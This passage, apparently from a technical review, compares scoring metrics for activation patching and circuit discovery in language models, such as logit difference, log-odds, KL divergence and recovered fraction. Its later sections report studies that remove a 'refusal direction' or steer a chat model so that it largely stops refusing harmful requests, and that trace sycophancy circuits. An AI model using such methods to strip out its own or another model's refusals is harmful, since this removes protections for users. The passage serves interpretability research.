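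In GPT-2 small, the first part is much larger than the second. If we treat the averages that Wang and colleagues report for the IOI task as if they came from a single prompt, the correct name has a probability of 0.49 and is 35 times as probable as the other name. The log-probability of the correct name is then −0.71, with −0.69 coming from tokens that are neither name and only −0.03 from the competing name. A component that lowers the wrong name's logit by 1 would raise the logit difference by 1 but the log-probability by less than 0.01. Someone who noised components on this task and measured the effect with log-probability would mostly be studying what makes GPT-2 produce either name at all.

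Log-probability is more sensitive to the rival token's logit in the corrupt run than in the clean run. Its slope with respect to any other token's logit is minus that token's probability. In the three-token example, the slope for "John" is −0.87 in the corrupt run and only −0.016 in the clean run. In the corrupt run, lowering the "John" logit slightly therefore increases the log-probability nearly as much as raising the "Mary" logit by the same amount. Heimersheim and Nanda list this sensitivity to both changes as a drawback of log-probability, because raising the right answer and suppressing a rival probably involve different mechanisms and may be worth tracking separately.

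### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice between probability and logit difference matters. In their first experiment, they revisited the claim by Meng and colleagues, based on probability scores, that a model recalls a fact mainly at the last token of the subject.

They built 145 pairs of factual prompts. The two prompts in a pair have the same length but different answers. For example, one asks for the city of the Eiffel Tower and the other for the city of the Kinkakuji Temple. On these prompts, GPT-2 XL gives the correct answer an average probability of 49%, and the average logit difference is 6.85. They patched clean MLP outputs into the corrupt run at every token position, five neighbouring layers at a time. Then they added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

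| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with another | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding Gaussian noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject, the last token looked more than four times as important as the middle tokens by probability, but only slightly more important by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the two metrics even ranked the positions differently. They found the same tendency with other window sizes and in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

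They don't explain the gap, but the shape of the probability curve is a likely cause. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01 in the corrupt run. At one position, patching a single layer adds 4 to its logit, and at another, patching any one of three layers adds 2. If the other logits stay fixed, the summed effects of these separate patches on the logit difference are 4 and 6, a ratio of 0.67. The summed effects on probability are 34.5 and 17.8 percentage points, a ratio of 1.9. Probability gives more weight to one large effect than to several moderate ones, even when the moderate ones add up to a larger change in logits.

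Heimersheim and Nanda say that probability produces "overly sharp patching plots" for this reason, so the 4.33 is weak evidence that the last token contributes four times as much. Under token replacement, however, both scores indicate that it contributes more than the middle tokens.

### A harmful head with no room to do harm

The second experiment used the IOI task. Besides the heads that help GPT-2 small produce the right name, Wang and colleagues had found two "negative name movers" that make that name less likely. These are heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). A method for finding the circuit should detect both.

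Zhang and Nanda exchanged the names to make corrupt prompts, patched each of the 144 heads in turn and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. Probability and logit difference detected the same five helpful heads. Logit difference also detected both negative heads, but probability missed one of them, head 11.10.

In the corrupt run, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The patching effects had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015. A head was detected as negative if its effect was at least two standard deviations below the mean, which put the cutoff at −0.027. To reach it, a head had to remove at least nine tenths of the correct name's remaining probability. Head 11.10 removed nearly three quarters, an effect of −0.022, and so missed the cutoff.

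Two variations support this explanation:

- When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt with noise instead, the correct name kept an average probability of 0.13. This left more room, and probability detected both negative heads.
- When they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer was only 0.0005. Probability detected neither negative head, while logit difference still could.

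In another test, they corrupted only the first two names. Probability again missed both negative heads, this time with noise as well as random names, while logit difference detected them in both cases. Raising the baseline probability therefore doesn't guarantee that probability will detect a negative head.

Zhang and Nanda recommend against probability largely because of these misses. They did not test log-probability, which has no lower limit. At p = 0.03, its slope is 0.97, so it should show the effect of a harmful head almost as well as the logit difference does. A fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 lowers log-probability by 1.3.

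Log-probability, though, can barely rise when the correct answer's probability is already close to 1. Corrupting a negative head in a noising experiment should raise the score. But if the clean run already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, neither probability nor log-probability can rise by more than about 0.01, so neither will reveal the head. The logit difference can still rise, because it has no limit in either direction.

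Probability can miss helpful heads too. Zhang and Nanda also studied a four-layer model that fills in argument names in Python documentation. With token replacement, they identified heads 3.0, 3.6 and five other combinations of head and position using logit difference, but only 3.0 and 3.6 using probability. Those two heads carry the argument name to the output.

Dividing by the baseline probability doesn't solve the problem. For arithmetic in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda tried a score from earlier work that includes the change in the correct answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupt run. This produced an extremely pronounced peak, which they traced to the tiny denominator. A proportional score also can't fall below −100%, which still limits how negative a harmful component's score can be.

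### Log-odds

The log-odds of the correct token remove the flat regions at both ends while still comparing that token with the entire vocabulary. They are defined as log(p / (1 − p)). Since p / (1 − p) equals exp(x) / S,

log-odds = x − log S

S does not depend on x, so raising the correct token's logit raises its log-odds by the same amount. The slope is 1 everywhere, as it is for the logit difference. The log-odds are in effect a logit difference in which all the other tokens together replace the wrong answer.

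Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, used log-odds to study how Llama-2 chat models behave when an instruction forbids the correct answer to a factual question, such as "California" for the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". They took each of the 1,057 components that write to the final position of the 7-billion-parameter model, replaced its output with the one from a run in which the correct answer was forbidden, and measured the direct effect on the answer's log-odds. Replacing the top 35 components suppressed the answer as much as replacing all of them.

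They justify choosing log-odds by comparing probabilities of 99% and 99.9999%. Going from the first to the second requires raising the token's logit by 9.22, if nothing else changes. The probability rises by less than 1 percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01, while the log-odds rise by the full 9.22. Going from 1% to 0.0001% requires lowering the logit by the same amount. The log-probability then falls by nearly 9.22, but the probability again changes by less than 1 percentage point.

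This matters in practice for confident models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) studies models trained to make sharp decisions, whose top probability often exceeds 0.95. It removes parts of the input, rather than patching activations, to see which ones mattered, but the same problem arises. In its example, two cues support the same decision, and removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper therefore measures each part's contribution to the log-odds rather than to the probability.

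Log-odds still depend on tokens other than the two names. When the noising patch above lowers both names' logits by 2, the log-odds of "Mary" fall from 1.87 to −0.02, even though the logit difference doesn't change. Separate effects on log-odds also may not add up to the joint effect. *Forbidden Facts* found that the sum of the components' individual effects was smaller than the effect of replacing them together, although the two matched closely for small groups of components, especially in the larger models.

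The name "log-odds ratio" can also be confusing. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses it for a patching score that doesn't involve the odds, p / (1 − p). The original version, which the paper credits to Arora and colleagues, compares the probabilities of two tokens after the same input, before and after the patch. The softmax totals cancel, so the score equals the change in logit difference. The paper's own version compares the probability of one token after two different inputs. Those totals don't cancel, so this version can saturate just as log-probability can.

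### Probability difference for many right answers

Probability remains common in tasks with large sets of right answers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, introduced the score that most of these studies use. In the greater-than task, with a start year of 1741, the probability difference is

P(42) + P(43) + ... + P(99) − (P(00) + P(01) + ... + P(41))

The probability difference ranges from −100%, when all the probability is on wrong years, to 100%, when it is all on right ones. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. It still scored 72.7% with everything outside the proposed circuit corrupted, but −36.6% with the circuit alone corrupted.

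*Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses the same score for greater-than, subject–verb agreement and hypernymy (naming the category something belongs to). In subject–verb agreement, any plural verb, such as "are" or "have", can correctly follow "The keys on the cabinet". In hypernymy, "diamonds, and other" could continue with "gems" or "gemstones". A sum of probabilities, unlike a mean of logits, weights each token by how likely the model is to produce it.

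*Beyond Patching* reports probability difference alongside logit difference even for single-token answers, on the grounds that a score bounded between −1 and 1 is easier to compare across prompts. The bounds do put every prompt on the same scale, but they also make the score saturate, so equal changes in the score can reflect unequal changes in the logits.

If all the probability is on two-digit years and A is the share on right ones, the score is 2A − 1. When a component raises the logits of all the right years by the same amount, the score changes with a slope of 2A(1 − A). At GPT-2 small's score of 81.7%, A would be about 0.91 and the slope about 0.17, a third of its maximum of 0.5. A component that strengthens an already good answer will therefore look less important than one that has the same effect on the logits when the model is undecided. The log-odds between the right and wrong years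 would avoid this problem.

Probability difference also falls when the model produces something other than a year, because that takes probability from the right answers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien acknowledge this and advise choosing prompts that put as much probability as possible on the task's possible answers.

A third limitation is that moving probability from one correct year to another does not change the probability difference. A model that always answered 99 would score a perfect 1 without reading the start year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien therefore also report "cutoff sharpness", the probability of the first year after the start year minus the probability of the year just before it. It was 6% for the full model and 8% for the circuit, so the circuit's cutoff is slightly sharper even though its probability difference is lower.

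Zhang and Nanda also compared metrics on this task, using the total probability of the right years and a logit difference between the right and wrong years. With token replacement, they detected three heads using probability and five using logit difference. One of the two additional heads, 6.9, is in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien found, so probability missed a head that an independent method supports. The other, 10.4, is not in that circuit. It may be a false positive, since this logit difference subtracts summed logits, a method that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* rejects.

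### Accuracy and rank

Accuracy measures only whether the correct token has the highest logit, and rank measures how many tokens have higher logits than the correct one. Neither changes if a patch shifts the logits without changing their order.

Suppose the correct answer trails by 3.5 logits in the corrupt run, and patching each of four heads closes the gap by 1 logit. Patching them one at a time never changes the answer, so all four appear to do nothing when measured by accuracy. But if the first three have already been restored, patching the fourth flips the answer, and that head appears responsible for the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about both errors and recommend continuous scores when searching for components. Hanna, Liu and Variengien give similar advice, because a search has to detect small shifts between clean and corrupt behaviour.

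Averaging over many prompts makes accuracy smoother, because a small change in the logits is enough to flip the top answer on some of them. But the average then mostly reflects the prompts that were already close to the threshold. GPT-2 small prefers the correct name on nearly every IOI prompt, and by a wide margin on average, so noising a head that contributes half a logit to the logit difference would probably flip very few. In the greater-than task, GPT-2's top prediction was a valid year on every prompt that Hanna, Liu and Variengien tested, so accuracy could not have risen, even though the probability difference was only 81.7%.

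The objection to accuracy is weaker when there is a complete circuit to test. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that accuracy is then, in a sense, what we care about, since the question is whether the model still gets the answer right. This seems reasonable as long as accuracy is reported with a continuous score. A circuit that halved every logit difference would choose between the two names as accurately as the full model, so the loss would not show up in accuracy alone.

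Several recent papers report both a logit-difference score and a score based on the model's top token. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports logit difference along with the share of trials in which the top token differs from the clean run's. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a model picks the largest of several numbers, reports a recovered fraction based on logit difference, along with the share of prompts on which the patched model's top token is the answer the patch should produce. In some cases that share is near zero, and the paper then treats the recovered fraction as a measure of how far the logit difference moved, not as a sign that the answer changed.

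Any accuracy figure also needs a definition of a correct answer. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* checks the patched answer's first token against the whole vocabulary. That token is only the number's leading digit, so an answer that mixes digits from two numbers can count as correct. For its ablations, the paper has the model write out the number and checks every digit.

### When log-probability is the right choice

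Log-probability is a good choice when the behaviour under study includes everything that makes the correct token likely. On an IOI prompt, a researcher might want to know how GPT-2 predicts that a name comes next, as well as which name. A head that raises the logits of all names is relevant to that question, but its effect cancels out in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". To reveal such heads with any metric, the corrupt prompt must be one where a name is not the expected next token.

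Log-probability also suits experiments with no obvious wrong answer, such as those on ordinary text, where any comparison token would be arbitrary. *When Attribution Patching Lies* uses the log-probability of the correct next token for its general sweeps over models. This is the negative of the training loss on that token, so it measures how well the model predicts it. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference overall, but still think log-probability is broadly a good metric and say that its lack of specificity may be intended.

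Log-probability can also be useful as a second score. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches clean activations into corrupt runs of a 36-layer Qwen model on 160 prompt pairs. It reports the logit difference and separate log-probabilities for the clean and corrupt answers. The log-probabilities help show whether a patch promotes one answer or suppresses the other, and they can also reveal patches that merely damage the output.

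How much saturation matters depends on the direction of patching. Denoising usually starts with the correct answer at a low probability, where the slope of log-probability is close to 1, so saturation affects only patches that restore most of the behaviour. Noising starts from the clean run, where log-probability may be almost flat if the model is confident. In that case, log-odds are safer if the experiment needs to compare the correct token with the whole vocabulary.

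## KL divergence and other scores that do not compare two tokens

Log-odds compare the correct token with all the others together, so someone still has to decide which token is correct. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids that choice by comparing the model's whole output distribution in a patched run with its distribution in the clean run. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

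If P is the clean distribution and Q is the distribution in the other run, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

Each term is the drop in a token's log-probability since the clean run, weighted by the token's clean probability. In the three-token example, the terms are:

| Token | Clean probability | Term for the corrupt run | Term for the patched run |
|---|---|---|---|
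| "Mary" | 0.867 | 3.47 | 0.83 |
| "John" | 0.016 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| "the" | 0.117 | 0 | −0.12 |
| KL divergence | | 3.40 | 0.66 |

The patch removes 81% of the divergence, a larger share than it recovered on any of the earlier scores. Nearly all of the divergence comes from "Mary". If the clean run gave "Mary" a probability of almost 1, the KL divergence would almost equal minus the log-probability of "Mary" in the run being scored, so the two scores behave alike when the model is confident.

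KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Zhang and Nanda put the clean distribution first, as does *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose the clean run splits its probability evenly between "Mary" and "her", and a patched run gives almost all of it to "Mary", leaving "her" with one in a million. The divergence is 6.2 with the clean distribution first and 0.7 with the patched distribution first. Now suppose the patched run instead halves the probability of both words and gives the rest to "banana", which had one in a million in the clean run. The two values swap. With the clean distribution first, the divergence therefore rises sharply when patching makes one of the clean run's likely tokens very unlikely, and much less when it makes an unlikely token likely.

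### Any departure counts

A patch can raise the logit difference above its clean value, but KL divergence can't fall below zero. The next table starts from the clean run of the three-token example and changes one logit at a time.

| Change to the clean run | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| "Mary" up by 2 | 6 | 0.14 |
| "Mary" down by 2 | 2 | 0.35 |
| "the" up by 2 | 4 | 0.32 |

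The second row shows what might happen if a circuit left out a harmful head, such as one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. The circuit would score better than the full model on logit difference but worse on KL divergence. The divergence is small, though, because "Mary" is already likely, so its probability has little room to rise. If its clean probability were 0.99, the same change would produce a divergence of only 0.01. Errors can also cancel. If a circuit omits one head that raises the "Mary" logit by 1 and another that lowers it by 1, its output could match the full model's, giving a divergence of zero.

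KL divergence includes every token, so it also changes with the logits of tokens other than the two names. In the last row, raising the logit of "the" has no effect on the choice between the names, yet it increases the divergence almost as much as lowering the logit of "Mary" by the same amount.

This matters for GPT-2 small, where about half the probability on an IOI prompt goes to tokens other than the two names. Conmy and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.24 for their implementation of the known IOI circuit, compared with 4.11 for the full model, and a KL divergence of 0.44. If these averages came from a single prompt, the weaker preference between the names would account for less than 0.01 of the 0.44, and losing that preference completely would account for only about 0.3. Prompts vary, so the true share is probably larger than 0.01, but most of the divergence seems to come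 from something other than the choice between the names. It could come from the probability of names in general, or from how the remaining probability is spread over thousands of other words.

Researchers can make KL divergence more specific by restricting the positions or tokens it covers. For induction, in which a model continues a repeated pair of tokens (after "A B ... A", it predicts "B"), Conmy and colleagues used 40 stretches of ordinary text, each 300 tokens long, and computed the divergence only at positions where such a repeat occurs. Researchers can also rescale the probabilities of the candidate answers to sum to 1 and compare only those. With two candidates, the divergence depends only on the logit difference and is lowest when that difference equals its clean value.

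### Searching for a circuit with KL divergence

The strongest case for KL divergence comes from automated search. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) algorithm starts with the full model and works backwards from the output. At each edge, or connection between two components, it replaces the value passing along that edge with the value from a corrupt prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

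They ran the same algorithm with each task's own score in place of KL divergence: logit difference for IOI and for completing Python documentation ("docstring"), and probability difference for Greater-Than. They then checked how well ACDC recovered the edges of circuits that researchers had found by hand. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect recovery and 0.5 is random guessing.

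| Task | KL divergence | Task's own score |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 |

The gap is very large on the first two tasks. (The paper's discussion treats docstring as an exception where the task's own score worked better, but the two areas are nearly equal and slightly favour KL divergence.)

Conmy and colleagues attribute the difference to over-optimisation. An algorithm built to maximise logit difference readily discards harmful components, and on IOI it could produce small circuits with a logit difference above 15.

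Aiming for the full model's logit difference, rather than the highest possible one, proved unstable. In one early run that maximised logit difference, the subgraph's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the known circuit's is about 3.55. When the subgraph's score is above the target, removing a helpful edge brings it closer, so the algorithm discards an edge it would have kept if the score had been below. The final circuit then depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the edges. A third rule, which removed any edge that barely changed the logit difference, did even worse on IOI than maximising it.

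They conclude that KL divergence was "the least flawed" of the metrics they tried, and they also value it because it applies to any next-token prediction without labels. But its advantage isn't general. On IOI, replacing the removed values with zeros instead of values from a corrupt prompt cut the area for KL divergence from 0.869 to 0.539, so the choice of ablation mattered at least as much as the choice of score. A gradient-based method in the same comparison did slightly better with the task's own score than with KL divergence on all three tasks. The experiment also tests logit difference as something to maximise over thousands of successive removals, so it is weaker evidence about using logit difference to measure one patch at a time, where effects do not accumulate.

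KL divergence also gave ACDC only limited help in finding harmful heads. With logit difference, ACDC never found the negative name movers at any threshold. With KL divergence it found them, but only at a threshold so low that it kept 443 edges, including edges to several heads that earlier work on IOI had not identified. One likely reason is that KL divergence grows very slowly near zero. In the three-token example, lowering the "Mary" logit by 1 from its clean value gives a divergence of 0.073, but lowering it by 0.1 gives only 0.0006. The negative name movers are in the last two layers, so ACDC tests their connections to the output early, while the subgraph is still close to the full model and a moderate change raises the divergence only slightly.

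A circuit that ACDC finds with KL divergence can also fail at the task. On docstring prompts, the full model has an average logit difference of 0.48 between the right argument name and the wrong ones. One search with KL divergence produced a 34-edge circuit that closely resembled the one researchers had found by hand. Its KL divergence was 1.2, and its average logit difference was −1.7, so it favoured a wrong name. A search with logit difference produced a larger circuit, of 98 edges, with a KL divergence of 0.67 and a logit difference of 0.32. The circuits differ in size, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two scores, but a reader couldn't tell from a divergence of 1.2 alone that the smaller circuit gets the answer wrong.

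### Detecting single heads

For single patches, KL divergence and logit difference mostly agree. Zhang and Nanda tried both in their IOI experiment. For KL divergence, they define a head's effect as how much patching it lowers the divergence from the clean run, so a harmful head has a negative effect.

With the prompt corrupted by exchanging the names, both scores detected both negative name movers, one of the two induction heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads (the heads that direct the name movers away from the repeated name). In the corrupt run, KL divergence doesn't have the floor that made probability miss one of the negative heads. Its slope with respect to a token's logit is the token's current probability minus its clean probability. For the correct name, that is roughly 0.03 − 0.49 = −0.46, so a head that lowers this logit raises the divergence noticeably.

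When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt with noise, they identified only two of the S-inhibition heads with KL divergence, but still identified three with logit difference. Head 0.10 also appeared harmful under KL divergence, although earlier work had shown that it helps by signalling that a name has appeared twice. It appeared harmful under probability too, and less strongly so under logit difference. Zhang and Nanda found that this head's usual attention pattern largely disappears under noise, so the noise is probably the main cause of the error. KL divergence may be more prone to such errors because it measures all the damage that noise does to the output, including damage unrelated to the names.

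In noising experiments, KL divergence also does not separate helpful heads from harmful ones. These experiments start from the clean run, where the divergence is zero, so every patch that changes the output gives a positive score. The researcher needs a second score to tell the two kinds of head apart.

KL divergence can also come out infinite because of rounding. Softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero in theory, but computers round very small numbers down to zero, and the formula then divides by zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, report infinite values at both single and double precision, for example with the small open model Pythia-160M. They used logit and probability differences in their main results instead, although their KL experiments led to much the same conclusions. Computing log-probabilities directly from the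 logits, rather than taking logarithms of rounded probabilities, should prevent most such failures.

### Attribution patching and the flat bottom of the curve

Patching every edge in GPT-2 small separately takes more than 30,000 runs of the model. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect from the gradient, or slope, of the score:

estimated change in score = (corrupt activation − clean activation) · (gradient of the score at the clean run)

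One run on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies this formula to the edges of a model and keeps those with the largest absolute estimates, a method it calls edge attribution patching (EAP).

Syed and colleagues had to replace KL divergence with each task's own score. At the clean run, every token's current probability equals its clean probability, so the slope of KL divergence with respect to every logit is zero. Activations affect the score only through the logits, so the gradient for every activation is also zero. The formula would therefore give an effect of zero for every edge in the model, however large the real effects are.

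With those scores, EAP recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. This was surprising, because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC performs, and the approximation was poor. On the docstring task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. For the worst outliers, the score changed quickly as the activation left its clean value and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change. Recovering a known circuit requires only a rough ranking of edges, which the estimates evidently provided, but they are much less suitable for reporting how large an effect is.

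One of several ways to keep using KL divergence is to take the gradient at the corrupt run, where the output differs from the clean run's and the gradient is not zero. This estimates the effect of denoising rather than noising.

Another is EAP-IG (the IG stands for integrated gradients), the variant from Hanna and colleagues that averages the gradient between the two inputs. It blends the token vectors of the corrupt and clean prompts in five steps and runs the model on each blend:

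score of an edge = (corrupt activation − clean activation) · (average gradient over the blended inputs)

The last of the five points is the clean prompt, so it contributes nothing when the score is KL divergence. The other four contribute because their outputs differ from the clean prompt's.

In the three-token example, suppose the activation is the logit of "Mary" and patching lowers it from 5 to 3. The true KL divergence after the patch is 0.35. The gradient at the clean run gives an estimate of 0. Averaging the gradients at logits of 3.4, 3.8, 4.2, 4.6 and 5 gives 0.27, and using more points would bring the estimate closer to 0.35.

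In a real model, the average doesn't converge to the effect of a single patch, because blending the inputs changes all the activations at once. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's estimates correlated better with the real patching effects than EAP's did, with correlations above 0.8 on every task. EAP-IG also ranked the few most important edges more accurately, but its estimates of the effects were not consistently more accurate than EAP's.

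Hanna and colleagues then used KL divergence to choose edges and the task's own score to judge the resulting circuits. On IOI, circuits that EAP-IG chose by logit difference levelled off at about 60% of the full model's performance, while real patching reached 80% or more. Circuits chosen by KL divergence did not fall behind in this way. On naming something's category, the KL version found a circuit of 2,000 edges that fully matched the model, when plain EAP was only halfway to the model's performance. But no circuit built from real patching scores did as well, and Hanna and colleagues suspect that the KL version may have done so by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer. If so, choosing edges by KL divergence doesn't reliably keep such heads in a circuit, even though the exact divergence should rise when they are missing.

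A third approach, from *When Attribution Patching Lies*, adds a term for the curvature of the score. In the logit example, the slope at the clean run is zero but the curvature is not, and the corrected estimate is 0.23. The correction takes one additional backward pass for each component, so the paper proposes using it only where the plain estimate looks unreliable. The test for this divides the curvature term by the plain estimate. With KL divergence at the clean run, the plain estimate is always zero, so the test would flag every component and each would need the additional pass.

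### Scoring a whole answer

The scores so far all measure the model's prediction of the next token. Many behaviours that researchers care about, such as refusing a harmful request or flattering the user, extend over whole sentences and have no single right wording.

Some studies score answers of a few tokens by summing the tokens' log-probabilities, and the most direct extension is to do the same for a whole reply written in advance. The sum falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.8, an answer of 5 tokens scores −1.1 and one of 20 tokens scores −4.5. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this, but it also reduces the effect of the words that matter on the score. If a patch changes the log-probability of a decisive "not" by 3 in a 30-token answer, the average changes by only 0.1.

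Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, used average log-probability per token to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each question, they stored one sycophantic answer and one normal answer, and subtracted the normal answer's average from the sycophantic one's. The difference was 0.25 with an instruction to be sycophantic and −0.15 with the opposite instruction. This shift of 0.40 is per token, so if both answers had 50 tokens, it would add up to 20 over the whole text.

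This score is continuous and covers the whole answer, but the model might never write either answer on its own. The probability of each token after the first also depends on stored text the model didn't choose. Once an answer begins with "You're absolutely right", the next words may be likely whether or not the patch removed the sycophancy.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu checked the score against behaviour by also letting the model write freely and having another model rate the results. A circuit of about 100,000 edges recovered 77% of the effect on the stored answers. In free writing, the circuit's sycophancy rating was 75.1, compared with 80.5 for the full model and 22.8 under the opposite instruction, so it recovered about 91% of the gap between those two. The score on stored answers was a reasonable guide here, though it understated how much of the behaviour remained.

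### Scoring only the first token

A common shortcut is to measure only how the reply begins. Chat models tend to open refusals with the same few words, so the probability of those words immediately after the prompt can stand in for the probability of a refusal. This reduces a long output to a single-token problem.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured refusal with log-odds at the end of the prompt and, separately, with a classifier that labeled complete replies. Their main intervention removes a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. They also ablated the 3,000 edges that contributed most to this direction. The table compares the two measures on harmful prompts, with the average log-odds converted to a probability.

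| Condition | Log-odds at the end of the prompt | Equivalent probability | Refusals in free writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.9 | 99.3% | 93.8% |
| Top 3,000 edges ablated | −9.7 | 0.006% | 20.3% |
| Direction removed in all layers | −12.6 | 0.0003% | 6.3% |

The first-token score ranks the three conditions correctly but greatly exaggerates how completely refusal has disappeared. Converting average log-odds to a probability is only approximate, since a few prompts could behave very differently from the rest. Even so, a model can evidently avoid its usual opening and still refuse. In another test on 64 prompts, removing the direction in all layers left the refusal rate at 31%.

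First-token scores can also mislead researchers who are comparing circuits. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu built two circuits of 10,699 edges each. Scored at the end of the prompt, one recovered 86% of the effect and the other 71%. When the model generated text freely, the first preserved 88% of the gap in refusal rates between the normal model and the one without the direction, but the second preserved only 30%. A researcher with only the first-token score might have called the second circuit a partial success.

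Scoring text the model writes freely measures the behaviour itself, but it is too slow and noisy for a search over edges, so it is more useful as a final check. With 64 prompts, the 95% interval for the second circuit's refusal rate ran from 39% to 64%, which is far too wide to rank a quarter of a million edges by their individual effects.

### Comparing tokens along a shared text

A compromise is to compare pairs of tokens at many positions in a reply. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did this to trace how steering, which adds or subtracts a direction inside the model, changes what the model writes. They generate one reply with steering and one without. They then run the steered and unsteered models on the same partial reply, find the most likely next token under each, and take the logit difference between those two tokens, skipping positions where the tokens are the same. They use a shared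 partial reply because the two generated replies soon diverge, so comparing them word by word would pair unrelated tokens. They credit this comparison to earlier work on steering by Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha.

The score keeps the advantages of logit difference without needing a stored answer or a list of typical openings. It also predicted behaviour well. An 8,000-edge circuit recovered 87% of the steering effect on this score. When the model wrote freely, full steering cut refusals from 98% to 3%, and steering through the circuit alone cut them to 9%. A random circuit of the same size had no effect.

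However, the score requires two versions of the model that behave differently on the same text, and it captures only the difference between them. Here, that difference is the route by which steering affects the output. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn that the unmodified model may refuse by a different route.

### Scoring an internal quantity

It is also possible to ignore the output and score something inside the model. If v is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the residual stream vector at some layer, then

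score = v · h

The projection of the activations h onto the refusal direction v is a single number that measures how far h lies along v. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu computed it at layer 15 and summed it over all the tokens in the prompt. As with the logit difference, each earlier component contributes to the total. Here the contributions add up exactly within a run, because the final normalisation comes later, and the score can't saturate through the softmax.

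The score works well for finding what produces the internal quantity it measures. A circuit of 699 edges, out of about 261,000 candidates, restored 99% of the projection after the direction was removed throughout the model. Finding such a circuit doesn't require deciding which words count as a refusal.

Testing whether the measured quantity affects behaviour requires a separate experiment. In the refusal experiment, the top 3,000 edges were ablated, then only the projection at layer 15 was restored, with the other activations left damaged. This raised the log-odds at the end of the prompt from −9.7 to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss. The result suggests that the projection matters for refusal, but it relies on the first-token score, so it doesn't establish that complete refusals returned at the same rate.

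For sycophancy, the internal score was a much poorer guide. In the model given the sycophantic instruction, replacing the projection on the sycophancy direction at layer 20 with its value under the opposite instruction removed only 30% of the preference for sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except the projection removed 49%, and replacing the full activations removed 81%. A circuit that perfectly reproduced the projection could therefore miss most of what makes the model sycophantic.

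Scoring edges by the projection alone can also miss some of the edges that matter most to what the model writes. Ablating one set of 50 edges lowered the sycophancy rating in free writing from 80 to 46, while ablating a random set of the same size lowered it only to 72. Yet the first set accounted for less than 9% of the difference in projection between the two instructions.

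## Recovered fraction: how the baselines set the scale

A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing how far it could have moved. A patch that raises the logit difference by 2 may have restored the whole behaviour or only a small part of it. Researchers therefore usually rescale the score so that the corrupt run is at 0 and the clean run is at 1:

recovered fraction = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

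The three terms are the same score measured in three runs. A recovered fraction of 0 means the patch had no net effect on the score. A value of 1 means the patched run scores the same as the clean run, although the two outputs may still differ in ways the score doesn't measure. A negative value means the patch moved the score further from its clean value, as we would expect from restoring one of GPT-2 small's negative name movers. A value above 1 means the patch moved the score past its clean value. With logit difference, this means the patched model prefers the right answer more strongly than the unpatched model does on the clean prompt.

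Noising starts from the clean run, so the natural quantity is the share of the gap that the patch destroys:

lost fraction = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupt)

Here 0 means no damage, and 1 means that patching one component brought the model's score to that of the corrupt run. A negative value means the patched model did better than the clean run. *A Implies B* (2024), which studies how Gemma and Mistral models solve short logic puzzles, uses this form to find important attention heads. Its score is the logit of the corrupt prompt's answer minus the logit of the clean prompt's answer, which rises as the patch does more damage, so its formula looks like the one for denoising. But tests of whole circuits usually keep the first formula even though they noise everything outside the circuit, so in those tests 1 means no damage.

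If components' effects are additive, denoising a component gives the same fraction as noising it. For an input to an AND or OR gate, one direction gives 0 and the other gives 1.

### One patch, four fractions

The next table collects the recovered fractions for the patch in the three-token example, which sets all three logits to 3. It adds a weaker patch and a stronger one, along with the limits of each fraction for these two prompts. (The clean value of KL divergence is 0, so its recovered fraction is 1 minus the patched value divided by the corrupt value.)

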